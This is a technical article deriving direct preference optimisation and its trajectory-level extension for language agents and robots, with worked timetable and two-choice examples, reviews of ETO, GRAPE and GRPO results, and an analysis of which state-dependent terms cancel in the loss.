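# Trajectory-level preference optimisation objectives for sequential decision making

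## Preferences, policies and the single-response objective

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, each labelled to show which response people preferred. Developers had previously trained a reward model on these comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) replaced both stages with a classification loss on the model's own probabilities. Trajectory-level preference optimisation applies the idea to whole sequences of decisions, such as the run of a software agent that searches and then answers, a conversation of many turns, or a robot's path through a room. Whether adding terms for the extra decisions gives the right objective depends on a cancellation in the original derivation, which holds for two responses to one prompt but can fail for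 longer interactions.

### States, actions and trajectories

The standard description of a sequential decision problem is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state is s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward r(s, a), and a rule for when the episode ends. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy from a start state s_0 to the end of the episode produces a trajectory s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1 and so on, with T actions.

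Suppose an assistant can query a railway timetable, and a user asks it for the last train from Leeds to York. This question is s_0. The assistant's first action, a_0, is a call to the timetable tool, which returns a listing. The question, call and listing together form s_1. The second action, a_1, is the answer to the user, which ends the episode, so T = 2. Current work on agents uses a similar format. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) defines a trajectory as actions alternating with returned observations, up to a final answer on which the whole reward depends. *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (2026) puts text replies and tool calls into one action set, and treats the process as partially observable because the agent observes only what a tool returns, not the underlying state of the world.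 Defining the state as the whole transcript so far handles this partial observability, because the transcript contains everything the policy can condition on. However, the next state may then be random from the assistant's perspective.

Ordinary preference tuning is a degenerate case of sequential decision making. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) writes it as an MDP with a single state, the prompt, and a single action, the full response, after which the episode ends (T = 1). A response is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model's probability for the string is the product of its probabilities for each token given the ones before. A response can therefore be treated as one action or as a sequence of actions, one per token. The original derivation of DPO treats it as one action and uses the conventional notation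 x for the prompt (s_0) and y for the response.

### Comparisons, rewards and the two-stage method

A comparison carries no number. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one by assuming that every response has a utility and that the probability of preferring y_1 to y_2 is the logistic function of the difference:

P(y_1 ≻ y_2 | x) = σ( r(x, y_1) − r(x, y_2) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal utilities give a probability of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each utility plus an independent random error, drawn from a standard Gumbel distribution, and picks the larger total. The model was applied to sequences before it was applied to language models. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning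 from human preferences*, showed people pairs of short clips of an agent's behaviour and took the utility of a clip to be the sum of the rewards along it. They likened the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference in points predicts who wins.

The formula uses only the difference between the two utilities, so adding the same constant to both changes nothing. No assignment of utilities can reproduce a cycle of preferences, but pooled data can contain one. Zeng and colleagues give the example of three people who each rank three answers consistently, but two of them prefer the first answer to the second, two prefer the second to the third, and two prefer the third to the first.

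The two-stage method starts from a language model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave an early version for text. In the first stage, one fits a reward model r_φ to the comparisons by minimising

−E[ log σ( r_φ(x, y_w) − r_φ(x, y_l) ) ],

where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other one. In the second stage, one holds r_φ fixed and looks for the policy π that maximises

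E[ r_φ(x, y) ] − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x) ),

with responses y sampled from π itself. Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model from which training began, and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from it:

KL( π ‖ π_ref ) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ].

This is the average log-ratio over the policy's own responses, which is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. The temperature β controls how strongly the objective penalises departure from the reference policy. Without a penalty, the policy can drift to responses unlike any the reward model saw in training, where its scores are unreliable, or collapse onto a few high-scoring ones. The procedure also requires a lot of memory and computation. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, count four models in memory under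 the usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO): the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a value model. Each gradient step also needs fresh samples.

### Deriving the loss

Rafailov and colleagues observed that the second stage has an exact solution on paper. Fix a prompt x and any reward r, and write the objective as one average:

Σ_y π(y|x) ( r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] ).

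Now define a candidate policy by tilting the reference policy towards high reward,

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),  with Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ).

Z(x) is the partition function, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x).

Put this expression in place of r in the objective. The reference policy drops out of the logarithms, and what remains is

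β log Z(x) − β KL( π(·|x) ‖ π_r(·|x) ).

The first term does not depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π = π_r. So π_r is the optimal policy, and the soft value V(x), which is the maximum of expected reward minus the KL penalty, equals β log Z(x).

Suppose the timetable listing is already in the prompt and the policy only has to write the answer. The reference policy gives a concise correct answer with probability 0.2, a rambling correct answer with probability 0.5 and a wrong time with probability 0.3. Let the rewards be 2, 1 and 0, and let β = 1. Then Z = 3.14, and the optimal probabilities are 0.47, 0.43 and 0.10. The rambling answer has a positive reward but a log-ratio of −0.14, because β log Z = 1.14 is subtracted from every reward. The concise answer's log-ratio is 0.86, so the two log-ratios differ by 1, the same as the difference in reward.

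For a real language model Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and nobody can compute it. The comparisons make that unnecessary. Write out the reward difference that the Bradley–Terry model requires, using the expression for r once for each response:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = β log[ π_r(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] + β log Z(x) − β log[ π_r(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] − β log Z(x).

Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears once with each sign and drops out. (A method that trains on single rated responses has no second copy to subtract, and must estimate the term instead.) What is left contains only the optimal policy and the reference policy. Replace π_r with a trainable policy π_θ, choose θ to make the observed labels as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss:

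L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ) ].

It has the same form as the reward-model loss, with β times the policy's log-ratio standing where r_φ stood.

Dropping Z(x) loses no generality. Two reward functions that differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x), produce the same preferences, because f(x) cancels in the reward difference. They also produce the same optimal policy, because the factor exp(f(x)/β) appears in both the numerator of π_r and Z(x). Rafailov and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that every family of rewards related in this way contains one of the form β log(π/π_ref).

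The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses, which a neural network of fixed size cannot do. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that under a restricted family of policies, minimising the loss amounts to projecting the true reward onto the rewards that the family can express, and that this projection can reverse preferences or lower the average reward. Sparse data cause a separate problem. Zeng and colleagues reproduce a toy case with three answers, in which the reference policy never gives the third and the only comparison prefers the first to the second. The DPO loss reaches its minimum once the second answer's probability is zero, regardless of how the policy divides the remaining probability between the first answer and the third, which does not appear in the data. The two-stage method keeps the third answer's probability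 at zero, because the KL penalty would otherwise be infinite.

Experimental results are mixed on how much this matters. In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation test, with GPT-4 as judge, DPO beat the human-written reference summaries about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. Zeng and colleagues cite a later dialogue comparison in which PPO won 42% of the time and DPO 30%, with the rest tied. Methods whose objectives are equivalent in theory can still produce different policies after training, and evidence from one or two tasks is not enough to show which method is better in general.

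### What the gradient does

Write u_θ(x, y) for β log[ π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ], the score of a response. The gradient of the loss is

−β E[ σ( u_θ(x, y_l) − u_θ(x, y_w) ) · ( ∇ log π_θ(y_w|x) − ∇ log π_θ(y_l|x) ) ].

Training steps against the gradient, so the second factor raises the log-probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The first factor is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that the current scores assign to the wrong label. At the start π_θ equals π_ref, so every score is zero and every pair has weight one half. A pair that the scores order correctly by a margin of 3 has weight 0.05 and hardly changes the policy, while a pair ordered incorrectly by the same margin has weight 0.95. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the language model to degenerate. β scales the whole step and also sets how quickly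 the weight approaches 0 or 1 as the log-ratios grow. The reference policy affects the gradient only through the weight.

Because scores measure change from the reference policy, a falling loss does not mean that the preferred response has become the more probable one. With β = 2 in the timetable example, the optimal policy gives the crisp answer with probability 0.33 and the rambling one with 0.49, although the crisp answer has the higher reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, show that this happens when the reference policy's log-probability for the worse response exceeds that for the better one by at least the reward gap divided by β. They conclude that the DPO derivation relies on an unstated assumption that the optimal policy ranks responses as people do, and that DPO and the two-stage method optimise different objectives where this assumption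 fails. That conclusion goes too far, because the identity between reward gaps and log-ratio gaps holds whichever way π_r ranks the pair. Yang and colleagues also grant that the two-stage method produces a policy that makes the worse response more probable in this case, as the best trade-off between reward and the KL penalty. Their example is better read as showing a problem with the KL penalty, which both methods share, when the reference policy is poor and β is large.

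### A shared prompt and a single decision

The cancellation of β log Z(x) relied on two conditions that may not hold for trajectories. Both responses started from the same prompt, and each was a single decision, so one constant was enough for normalisation and the policy alone determined the probability of every y.

Suppose an annotator compares two stretches of the timetable assistant's work, one starting just after the tool returned a clean listing and the other just after an error message. The same three kinds of answer are available in both places, with the same reference probabilities, but each earns 1 less after the error. Subtracting 1 from every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged and lowers β log Z from 1.14 to 0.14 (with β = 1 again). Under the Bradley–Terry model, the annotator prefers the crisp answer after the listing to the crisp answer after the error with probability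 0.73. The DPO formula gives 0.5 because the two answers have identical log-ratios and the formula omits the difference of 1 between the two values of β log Z. Training on such pairs would shift the policy's answers to fit a reward gap that those answers did not cause.

The complete run from question to answer breaks the other condition because it contains two decisions, separated by a listing that the assistant did not write. Applying the formula for π_r to the whole run, as if it were one long response y, would multiply the probability of each run, including its listing, by exp(r/β). If users are happier when a late train exists, the "optimal policy" would make late trains more common in the listings, which no policy can affect.

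Working decision by decision avoids that problem, but each state then has its own normalising constant, and these constants do not generally cancel between two trajectories that pass through different states after s_0. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) showed in *From r to Q* that for text generation, where each new token extends the transcript, the constants reduce to a single term, V(s_0), which cancels when both trajectories share a start state. This result does not cover a tool that can return different listings for the same call.

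## From one response to a trajectory: the sum of log-ratios

When an agent runs in an environment, the policy supplies the probability of each action and the environment supplies the probability of each state that follows. Write ρ(s_0) for the probability of the start state. The trained policy then produces a trajectory τ with probability

p_θ(τ) = ρ(s_0) · Π_{t=0}^{T−1} π_θ(a_t | s_t) P(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t).

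The reference policy would face the same ρ and the same P, so both divide out of the ratio p_θ(τ)/p_ref(τ). Taking logarithms leaves a sum over the policy's own decisions:

log[ p_θ(τ) / p_ref(τ) ] = Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} log[ π_θ(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ].

Suppose the timetable assistant makes its tool call with probability 0.6 and writes its answer with probability 0.8, while the reference policy's probabilities are 0.5 and 0.4. The tool returns that particular listing with probability 0.1 in both cases. The trained policy then produces the whole run with probability 0.048 and the reference policy with probability 0.02. The ratio is 2.4, or 1.2 times 2, because the tool's 0.1 cancels. We can therefore compute the ratio without knowing P, even in a random environment, as long as the environment responds to an action with the same probabilities whichever policy took it.

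What counts as the environment depends on which part of the system is being trained. In *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*, Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) split an agent into a planner, a tool executor, a verifier and a generator that writes the final answer, and run all four on a language model. Only the planner is trained, so the other three modules count as part of the environment. Their probabilities therefore divide out of the ratio, including the probability of the final answer.

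### Why tool outputs and user messages are masked

A language model receives the transcript as one string of tokens and assigns a probability to every token, including those that a tool or a user wrote. For these tokens, the probability is only an estimate of what the environment would return. This estimate changes as the parameters change, so its ratio to the reference model's estimate is not one. A sum over the whole string would include these ratios, and training on it would teach the assistant to predict the listings in preferred runs and stop predicting those in rejected runs. A listing can also have far more tokens than the call that produced it, so the unwanted terms could outweigh the wanted ones.

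Implementations avoid this with a mask, which multiplies the log-probability of each token by one if the agent wrote it and by zero otherwise. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) joins the instruction, actions and observations into one sequence and masks the instruction and observations. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) also sums log-probabilities over action tokens only. Masked tokens still affect the result, because they stay in the context on which later actions depend. *PACT* (2026), a training method for tool-using agents, similarly defines a trajectory so that observations come from the environment and serve only as context. Reasoning that the agent writes before a tool call counts as part of the action, because the agent produced it. User messages are masked, whether they come from a person or from a second language model acting as the user.

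### From the soft Bellman equation to the loss

The ratio of probabilities says nothing yet about reward. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues make the connection for text generation, but the derivation works for any deterministic environment. The objective is now the expected sum, over all steps, of reward minus the penalty for departing from the reference policy:

E[ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} ( r(s_t, a_t) − β log[ π(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] ) ].

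Start from the last decision. Nothing follows it, so the single-response solution applies: the optimal policy tilts the reference policy by exp(r/β), and the soft value of the state is β log Z. One step earlier, an action earns its own reward and also leads to a state whose soft value is now known. The problem has the same form as before, with r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) in place of r. Working back to the start gives the soft Bellman equation,

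V(s_t) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s_t) exp( [ r(s_t, a) + V(s′) ] / β ),

where s′ is the state that action a leads to and V is zero at the end of the episode. The optimal policy in each state is

π*(a_t|s_t) = π_ref(a_t|s_t) exp( [ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t) ] / β ).

Taking logarithms gives the identity on which the trajectory objective rests:

β log[ π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] = r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

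The right-hand side is the action's advantage, which is how much its value exceeds the soft value of the state in which the agent took it. The advantage includes later rewards as well as the immediate one, so the log-ratio can be positive for an unrewarded action that leads to a valuable state, or negative for a rewarded action that reduces later rewards enough.

Now sum over the trajectory. With three steps the value terms are

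[V(s_1) − V(s_0)] + [V(s_2) − V(s_1)] + [V(s_3) − V(s_2)] = V(s_3) − V(s_0).

Each intermediate value appears once with each sign. The last value is zero because the episode is over, so only −V(s_0) remains, and the same telescoping happens at any length. Moving it to the other side gives

Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} r(s_t, a_t) = β Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} log[ π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] + V(s_0).

The return, or total reward, is the trajectory score plus the soft value of the start state. The Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two returns. If both trajectories start in s_0, then V(s_0) cancels, as β log Z(x) did for two responses to one prompt. Replacing π* with the trainable policy gives the loss:

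L(θ) = −E[ log σ( β Σ_{t=0}^{T_w−1} log[ π_θ(a_t^w|s_t^w) / π_ref(a_t^w|s_t^w) ] − β Σ_{t=0}^{T_l−1} log[ π_θ(a_t^l|s_t^l) / π_ref(a_t^l|s_t^l) ] ) ].

The superscripts w and l mark the preferred and less preferred trajectories, which may differ in length. The derivation assumes deterministic transitions, undiscounted rewards, and trajectories that share a start state and run to the end of an episode. If a comparison stops at step K, before the episode ends, V(s_K) remains in the sum.

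As in the single-response case, the form loses no generality. For any reward assigned to individual tokens, some policy has log-ratios that reproduce the same preferences between complete responses to a prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove this using the fact that the soft value acts as a potential, a function of state whose successive differences can be added to the reward without changing the optimal policy.

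Much of the work on agents, including that of Song and colleagues and Truong and colleagues, derives this loss more briefly by replacing y with τ in the single-response derivation. In a deterministic environment, the two derivations agree because the partition function over whole trajectories equals exp(V(s_0)/β). In a random environment, the shorter derivation assumes that the optimal policy can change the environment's own probabilities, as if the assistant could make late trains more common. The sum of log-ratios is the same in both cases, so the loss formula doesn't show when this assumption has failed.

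### Two choices in a row

A small example shows where the future value goes. An agent chooses L or R twice, and then the episode ends. Only the complete path has a utility: 2 for LL, 0 for LR, and 1 for both RL and RR. The reference policy picks each option with probability one half, and β = 1.

After a first L, the soft value is V(L) = log[(e² + e⁰)/2] = 1.434. After a first R, both continuations are worth 1, so V(R) = 1. At the start, V(s_0) = log[(e^1.434 + e^1)/2] = 1.240. The optimal policy chooses L first with probability 0.607. It then chooses L again with probability 0.881 after a first L, and chooses L or R with equal probability after a first R.

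| Path | Utility | First log-ratio | Second log-ratio | Trajectory score | Probability under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LL | 2 | 0.194 | 0.566 | 0.760 | 0.534 |
| LR | 0 | 0.194 | −1.434 | −1.240 | 0.072 |
| RL | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | 0.197 |
| RR | 1 | −0.240 | 0 | −0.240 | 0.197 |

Every score is the utility minus 1.240. The scores of LL and RL are 0.760 and −0.240, so they differ by 1, the same as their utilities.

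The optimal policy favours L because it can choose again there and will usually choose well. Its expected utility from L is 1.762, and subtracting a penalty of 0.328 for departing from the reference policy gives the value of 1.434. Immediate reward alone would not separate L from R, because the first choice earns no reward. Averaging over the reference policy's next choices would not separate them either, because both branches then have a mean utility of 1.

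The loss does not take that value as an input. Suppose the data contain enough comparisons to determine the preference probabilities between all four paths. LL and LR share their first action, so its log-ratio cancels and the comparison depends only on the second choice. The utility gap of 2 sets the odds of L over R in that state, and since the two probabilities must sum to one, the log-ratio of the second L must be 0.566. In the comparison of LL with RL, this accounts for 0.566 of the required gap of 1. The first choice must account for the other 0.434, which is exactly V(L) − V(R). Data comparing only LL with RL would fix the sum of the two contributions but not how it is divided between them.

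The gradient has the same form as in the single-response case, except that a sum over actions replaces each response's log-probability, so the same weight multiplies every action's term in the pair. The update therefore increases the log-probability of a bad action in the preferred trajectory with the same weight as that of the action that made the trajectory preferred, unless the bad action also occurs in the same state in the other trajectory.

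In a deterministic environment, the score of any policy other than the reference is negative when averaged over runs of the reference policy, because the average equals −β times the KL divergence from the reference policy to the trained one. Negative averages are easy to misread in training logs. In the example, the four scores average −0.240 although the policy is optimal. Rafailov and colleagues use this property to explain why the probability of preferred responses often falls during DPO. Developers commonly fine-tune the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses resemble its own samples, and their average score has to fall as the trained policy moves away from the reference.

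They also used the identity to make a prediction about search. Choosing the next few tokens to maximise reward plus future value, with the reference policy's log-probability included, should be equivalent to choosing the tokens most probable under the optimal policy, because the values telescope again. Beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and extends the most probable, should therefore improve on ordinary sampling. On 256 summarisation prompts, with GPT-4 as judge, a search with five beams raised the win rate of a 2.8-billion-parameter DPO model by 10 to 15 percentage points. With more beams, the summaries became very long and the win rate fell. The gain with five beams fits the theory, but the later drop suggests that the trained log-ratios estimate the advantage imperfectly and that a hard enough search exploits the errors.

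### Tokens, turns and whole responses

The derivation leaves open what counts as one action. It could be a token, a turn (a complete tool call or message), or everything the agent writes in the episode. A turn's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so grouping tokens into turns, or turns into one long response with the observations masked, does not change the total. The loss and its gradient are therefore identical in all three cases, provided β and the mask stay the same and the loss does not weight the terms or divide by length.

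The unit affects whether the derivation holds. Within a turn, each token extends the transcript, so the deterministic Bellman equation is exact. At the end of a turn, the tool or the user responds, possibly at random, so the equation needs another term even if the agent's whole run is described as a sequence of tokens.

The equality can fail when a method weights units differently. In *2D-DPO*, Li, He and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 score every sentence of a response for qualities such as correctness and clarity, then multiplied each sentence's log-ratios by its score. They describe this as adjusting β within the response, which would be exact if the multiplier depended only on the state. The soft values, recomputed for the varying temperature, would then still telescope. But the score depends on the sentence the model wrote. A penalty that varies with the action leads to a different optimal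 policy, and the sum of weighted log-ratios no longer equals the return minus V(s_0). The method may still be useful as a heuristic, though the gains were small. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, a 7-billion-parameter model won 30.3% of comparisons after 2D-DPO and 29.4% after ordinary DPO, with confidence intervals of about ±2 points.

Another change is to give each step its own logistic loss. Suppose a pair has two decisions and the preferred trajectory is ahead by 2 on the first and behind by 1 on the second. The summed loss uses the total lead of 1 and gives both decisions a weight of 0.27. Separate losses give the first decision a weight of 0.12 and the second 0.73, so most of the training goes into reversing the deficit on the second. That is sensible if the preferred trajectory was better at both steps, but a label on the whole trajectory does not establish this,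 and the summed loss does not require it.

### Early use on language agents and robots

Song and colleagues ran one of the first thorough tests of the trajectory loss on language agents. Their method, exploration-based trajectory optimisation (ETO), begins with supervised fine-tuning on expert trajectories. The agent then attempts each training task once. If its final reward differs from the expert's, ETO pairs the two runs and prefers the one with the higher reward. If both runs succeed, ETO discards the pair. The agent trains on the remaining pairs with the summed loss, and the loop can then repeat with new failures from the improved agent.

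Each round takes the current agent as its new reference policy, so the penalty loosens over successive rounds even though β stays fixed. If every round reached its theoretical optimum in a deterministic environment, two rounds at β would give the same policy as one round at β/2. In the two-choice example, a second round would raise the probability of LL from 0.53 to 0.78.

The main tests used Llama-2-7B-Chat on three simulated environments: WebShop (buying products on a website), ScienceWorld (school science experiments in text) and ALFWorld (household tasks in text). Expert runs averaged about 5, 14 and 10 turns. The scores below are average rewards multiplied by 100, and "unseen" marks task variations that were not in training.

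| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld, seen | ScienceWorld, unseen | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Further fine-tuning on the agent's successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| PPO | 64.2 | 59.4 | 51.7 | 22.1 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The gain of 12 points on unseen ScienceWorld tasks is the most striking result, since fine-tuning on the agent's own successes added only about one point. The failed runs evidently contained information missing from the successful ones. The PPO figures are weaker evidence because Song and colleagues attribute PPO's collapse on ALFWorld to unstable training, and a better-tuned run might have done much better.

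ETO also depended heavily on its starting point. Without the expert fine-tuning stage, it lowered the untuned model's WebShop score from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning that model on its own successes raised the score to 48.4, and adding ETO afterwards raised it to 51.2. On WebShop and ScienceWorld, the first two rounds of ETO improved the agent, but later rounds eventually made it worse. On ALFWorld, the agent fell below the fine-tuned baseline by the second round. Song and colleagues blame overfitting, since every round reuses the same tasks and expert runs, though the loosening penalty could also have contributed. They also acknowledge that pairing complete runs treats the agent as wrong from its first action, when it may have gone wrong only halfway through.

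Later the same year, *GRAPE* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) applied the summed loss to robots. It fine-tuned OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs a movement. *GRAPE* generated many attempts at each task and ranked them by a combination of task success, the model's own log-likelihood for the attempt, and a penalty computed for each stage of the movement. It paired the best attempts with the worst from the same initial state, trained on these pairs with the summed loss, and then repeated the procedure with new attempts. The paper's derivation writes the partition function as Z(ζ), which depends on the trajectory ζ and so would not cancel between two attempts, but the loss it uses requires the partition function to depend only on the instruction and the initial state.

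On real robots, GRAPE succeeded 50.3% of the time on average across 30 tasks, compared with 39.3% for a version of DPO with preferences defined at each step and 32.3% for supervised fine-tuning. In simulation, the full method averaged 43.1%, but only 34.6% when the ranking was replaced by pairing a random success with a random failure. Changing the cost function also changed what the robot learned, and a version ranked for safety cut real-world collisions from 53% to 30%. These results show that the summed loss can train a robot towards an objective defined on whole movements. They do not test the derivation, because a physical robot's next camera image is not a deterministic function of its last image and movement.

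### Practice in 2026

Both systems are now outdated. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), an overview of the field, describes agentic reinforcement learning as the usual approach for complex tasks with tools. In this approach, the agent keeps acting in the environment while it trains. A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several runs of the same task from the current policy and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

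Truong and colleagues show that, with pass-or-fail rewards and a simplified update, GRPO's gradient is an average over all pairs of a successful and a failed run in the group. Each pair contributes the same difference of gradients as in trajectory-level DPO, but the weights differ. With m successes and n failures among K runs, GRPO multiplies the average by √(mn)/K, which is 0.5 for two of each and zero if all runs succeed or all fail. DPO gives a pair more weight the worse the current scores order it. With different weights, the summed gradients can point in different directions, so Truong and colleagues' conclusion that DPO preserves GRPO's direction of optimisation holds only for individual pairs. GRPO also draws its pairs from the current policy, while DPO may train on old pairs.

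Chen and Yuille compared ETO with GRPO on the newer Qwen3.5 models, using three random seeds for each result. On the retail tasks of τ-bench, where an agent serves a simulated customer over many turns, the 9-billion-parameter model succeeded 21.7% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 20.9% after ETO and 40.0% after GRPO. ETO's standard deviation was 11.8 points, which Chen and Yuille take as a sign that learning from full trajectories has high variance. However, this evidence comes from only one model size. With 2 and 4 billion parameters, ETO improved on supervised fine-tuning by 10 to 12 points, came within 4 points of GRPO, and had a standard deviation of about 2 points. On a benchmark of shorter tool-use tasks, ETO matched or beat GRPO at every size.

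Developers who still use DPO for agents often apply it to single decisions. Chen and Yuille's own method compares the expert's action with a plausible mistake by the current model in the same state. It reached 41.4% on the τ-bench test, and each training step used 1.6 times the resources of a supervised fine-tuning step, against 13.6 times for GRPO. *Davinci-Tool* (2026) follows supervised fine-tuning with DPO on 1,150 pairs of decisions, each pair sharing a context. It labels each pair by running both alternatives to the end of the task, but the loss covers only the one decision where they differ.

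Tang (2026), in *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning*, cuts successful and failed runs at the turn where they first take different actions, and contrasts this with ETO, which uses complete runs. Training on 161 such pairs raised the average reward on 375 customer-service tasks from 0.338 to 0.355, a small gain measured on the benchmark that supplied the pairs. Across the 16 training configurations Tang tried, the agent improved when the preferred actions kept a positive score and got worse when that score turned negative, even if training had separated preferred from rejected actions more widely. A falling score on preferred actions may be expected in theory, but it can also mean that the policy is losing abilities it had.

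The full-trajectory loss is still used, mainly as one component among several. Truong and colleagues add it to a second loss that matches similar states in the two runs and compares the actions taken there. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require search and other tools, their agent scored 17.2% before training. It scored 21.3% with trajectory-level DPO alone, 33.1% with a variant of GRPO, and 41.7% with the combined objective and extra weight on difficult pairs. The matched states are similar but rarely identical, so their soft values do not cancel as V(s_0) does.

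## Which state-dependent terms cancel

The matched states in Truong and colleagues' method leave a difference between two soft values in each comparison. Other objectives leave other state-dependent terms, such as a bonus for reaching a milestone, a cost for each step or a value estimate from a second model. Write S_θ(τ) for the trajectory score and C(τ) for the sum of all state-dependent terms along the trajectory. The predicted preference is then

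P(τ_w ≻ τ_l) = σ( S_θ(τ_w) − S_θ(τ_l) + C(τ_w) − C(τ_l) ).

A state-dependent term cancels if and only if its sum C(τ) is the same for the preferred trajectory τ_w and the rejected trajectory τ_l, because these sums enter the objective only through the difference C(τ_w) − C(τ_l). A term can therefore cancel even if it is large, intractable like β log Z(x), or different at individual steps of the two trajectories.

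The test applies to each pair separately, so a loss can be exact on one dataset and wrong on another, depending on how the developer chose the pairs.

### Applying the test

A function of the prompt, g(s_0), cancels when both trajectories start from the same prompt, because it has the same value on both. It does not cancel if a dataset pairs an answer to an easy question with an answer to a hard one.

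Terms on a shared prefix also cancel. Suppose two runs of the timetable assistant make the same tool call, receive the same listing and then give different answers. The runs are identical up to and including s_1, so V(s_0), V(s_1), any other quantity attached to those states and the log-ratio of the tool call all cancel, leaving only the terms after s_1 to check.

The successive differences of a potential Φ telescope in the same way as those of the soft value:

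Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} [ Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) ] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0).

Two trajectories with the same start and the same potential at the end therefore have equal sums.

The sum of an unconstrained function f(s_t) over the visited states does not telescope. The sums for two trajectories are equal if both visit each state the same number of times, as when a robot inspects the same rooms in a different order and the state records only the current room. For a language agent, the state is the whole transcript, so two runs share no states after they diverge, and their sums are equal only by coincidence. A one-time milestone bonus is a term of this kind. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies reward functions written by language models, points out that such a bonus avoids repeated accumulation but can still change which trajectory ranks higher. Bonuses at every step are worse, because they can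 reward an agent for delaying the end of the episode.

A constant c added at each step adds up to cT over T steps, so it cancels only between trajectories of equal length. With c = 0.1, a 14-step run receives 0.9 more than a 5-step run. If their scores are otherwise equal, the predicted probability of preferring the longer run is 0.71 instead of 0.5.

Discounting complicates the telescoping. If a reward at step t counts for γ^t of its face value, with γ between 0 and 1, the identity for the optimal policy in a deterministic environment becomes

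β log[ π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] = r(s_t, a_t) + γV(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

Multiply each step by γ^t before adding. The term γ^(t+1) V(s_{t+1}) then appears once with each sign, and the discounted return equals β times the discounted sum of log-ratios, plus V(s_0). The log-ratios must therefore carry the same discount as the rewards. If a developer adds them without the discount, the result is

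β Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} log[ π*(a_t|s_t) / π_ref(a_t|s_t) ] = Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} r(s_t, a_t) − V(s_0) − (1 − γ) Σ_{t=1}^{T−1} V(s_t).

The last sum runs over every intermediate state and does not generally cancel. With γ = 0.95, it equals 2 for a trajectory with twenty intermediate states of value 2, and 1 if those states each have value 1. The rewards on the right are also undiscounted, so the formula no longer matches an annotator who judges by discounted return.

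*World Potential Model* (2026), which uses potentials to measure progress towards a goal, examines the opposite mismatch, where undiscounted potential differences enter a discounted return. It compares two three-step runs that both end with a potential of 1. One reaches 1 at the first step and stays there, while the other remains at 0 until the last step. The first run's total is 1 and the second's is γ², which is 0.81 if γ = 0.9. The totals are equal at γ = 1. This effect changes the objective, although a developer who wants early progress may welcome it.

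| Term | Sum over the trajectory | When it cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Function of the prompt, g(s_0) | g(s_0) | Same start state |
| Any term on a shared prefix | Identical on both | Always |
| Potential difference | Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0) | Same start state and equal potential at the end |
| Free function of state | Σ f(s_t) | Only if the two sums happen to agree |
| Constant per step | cT | Equal lengths |
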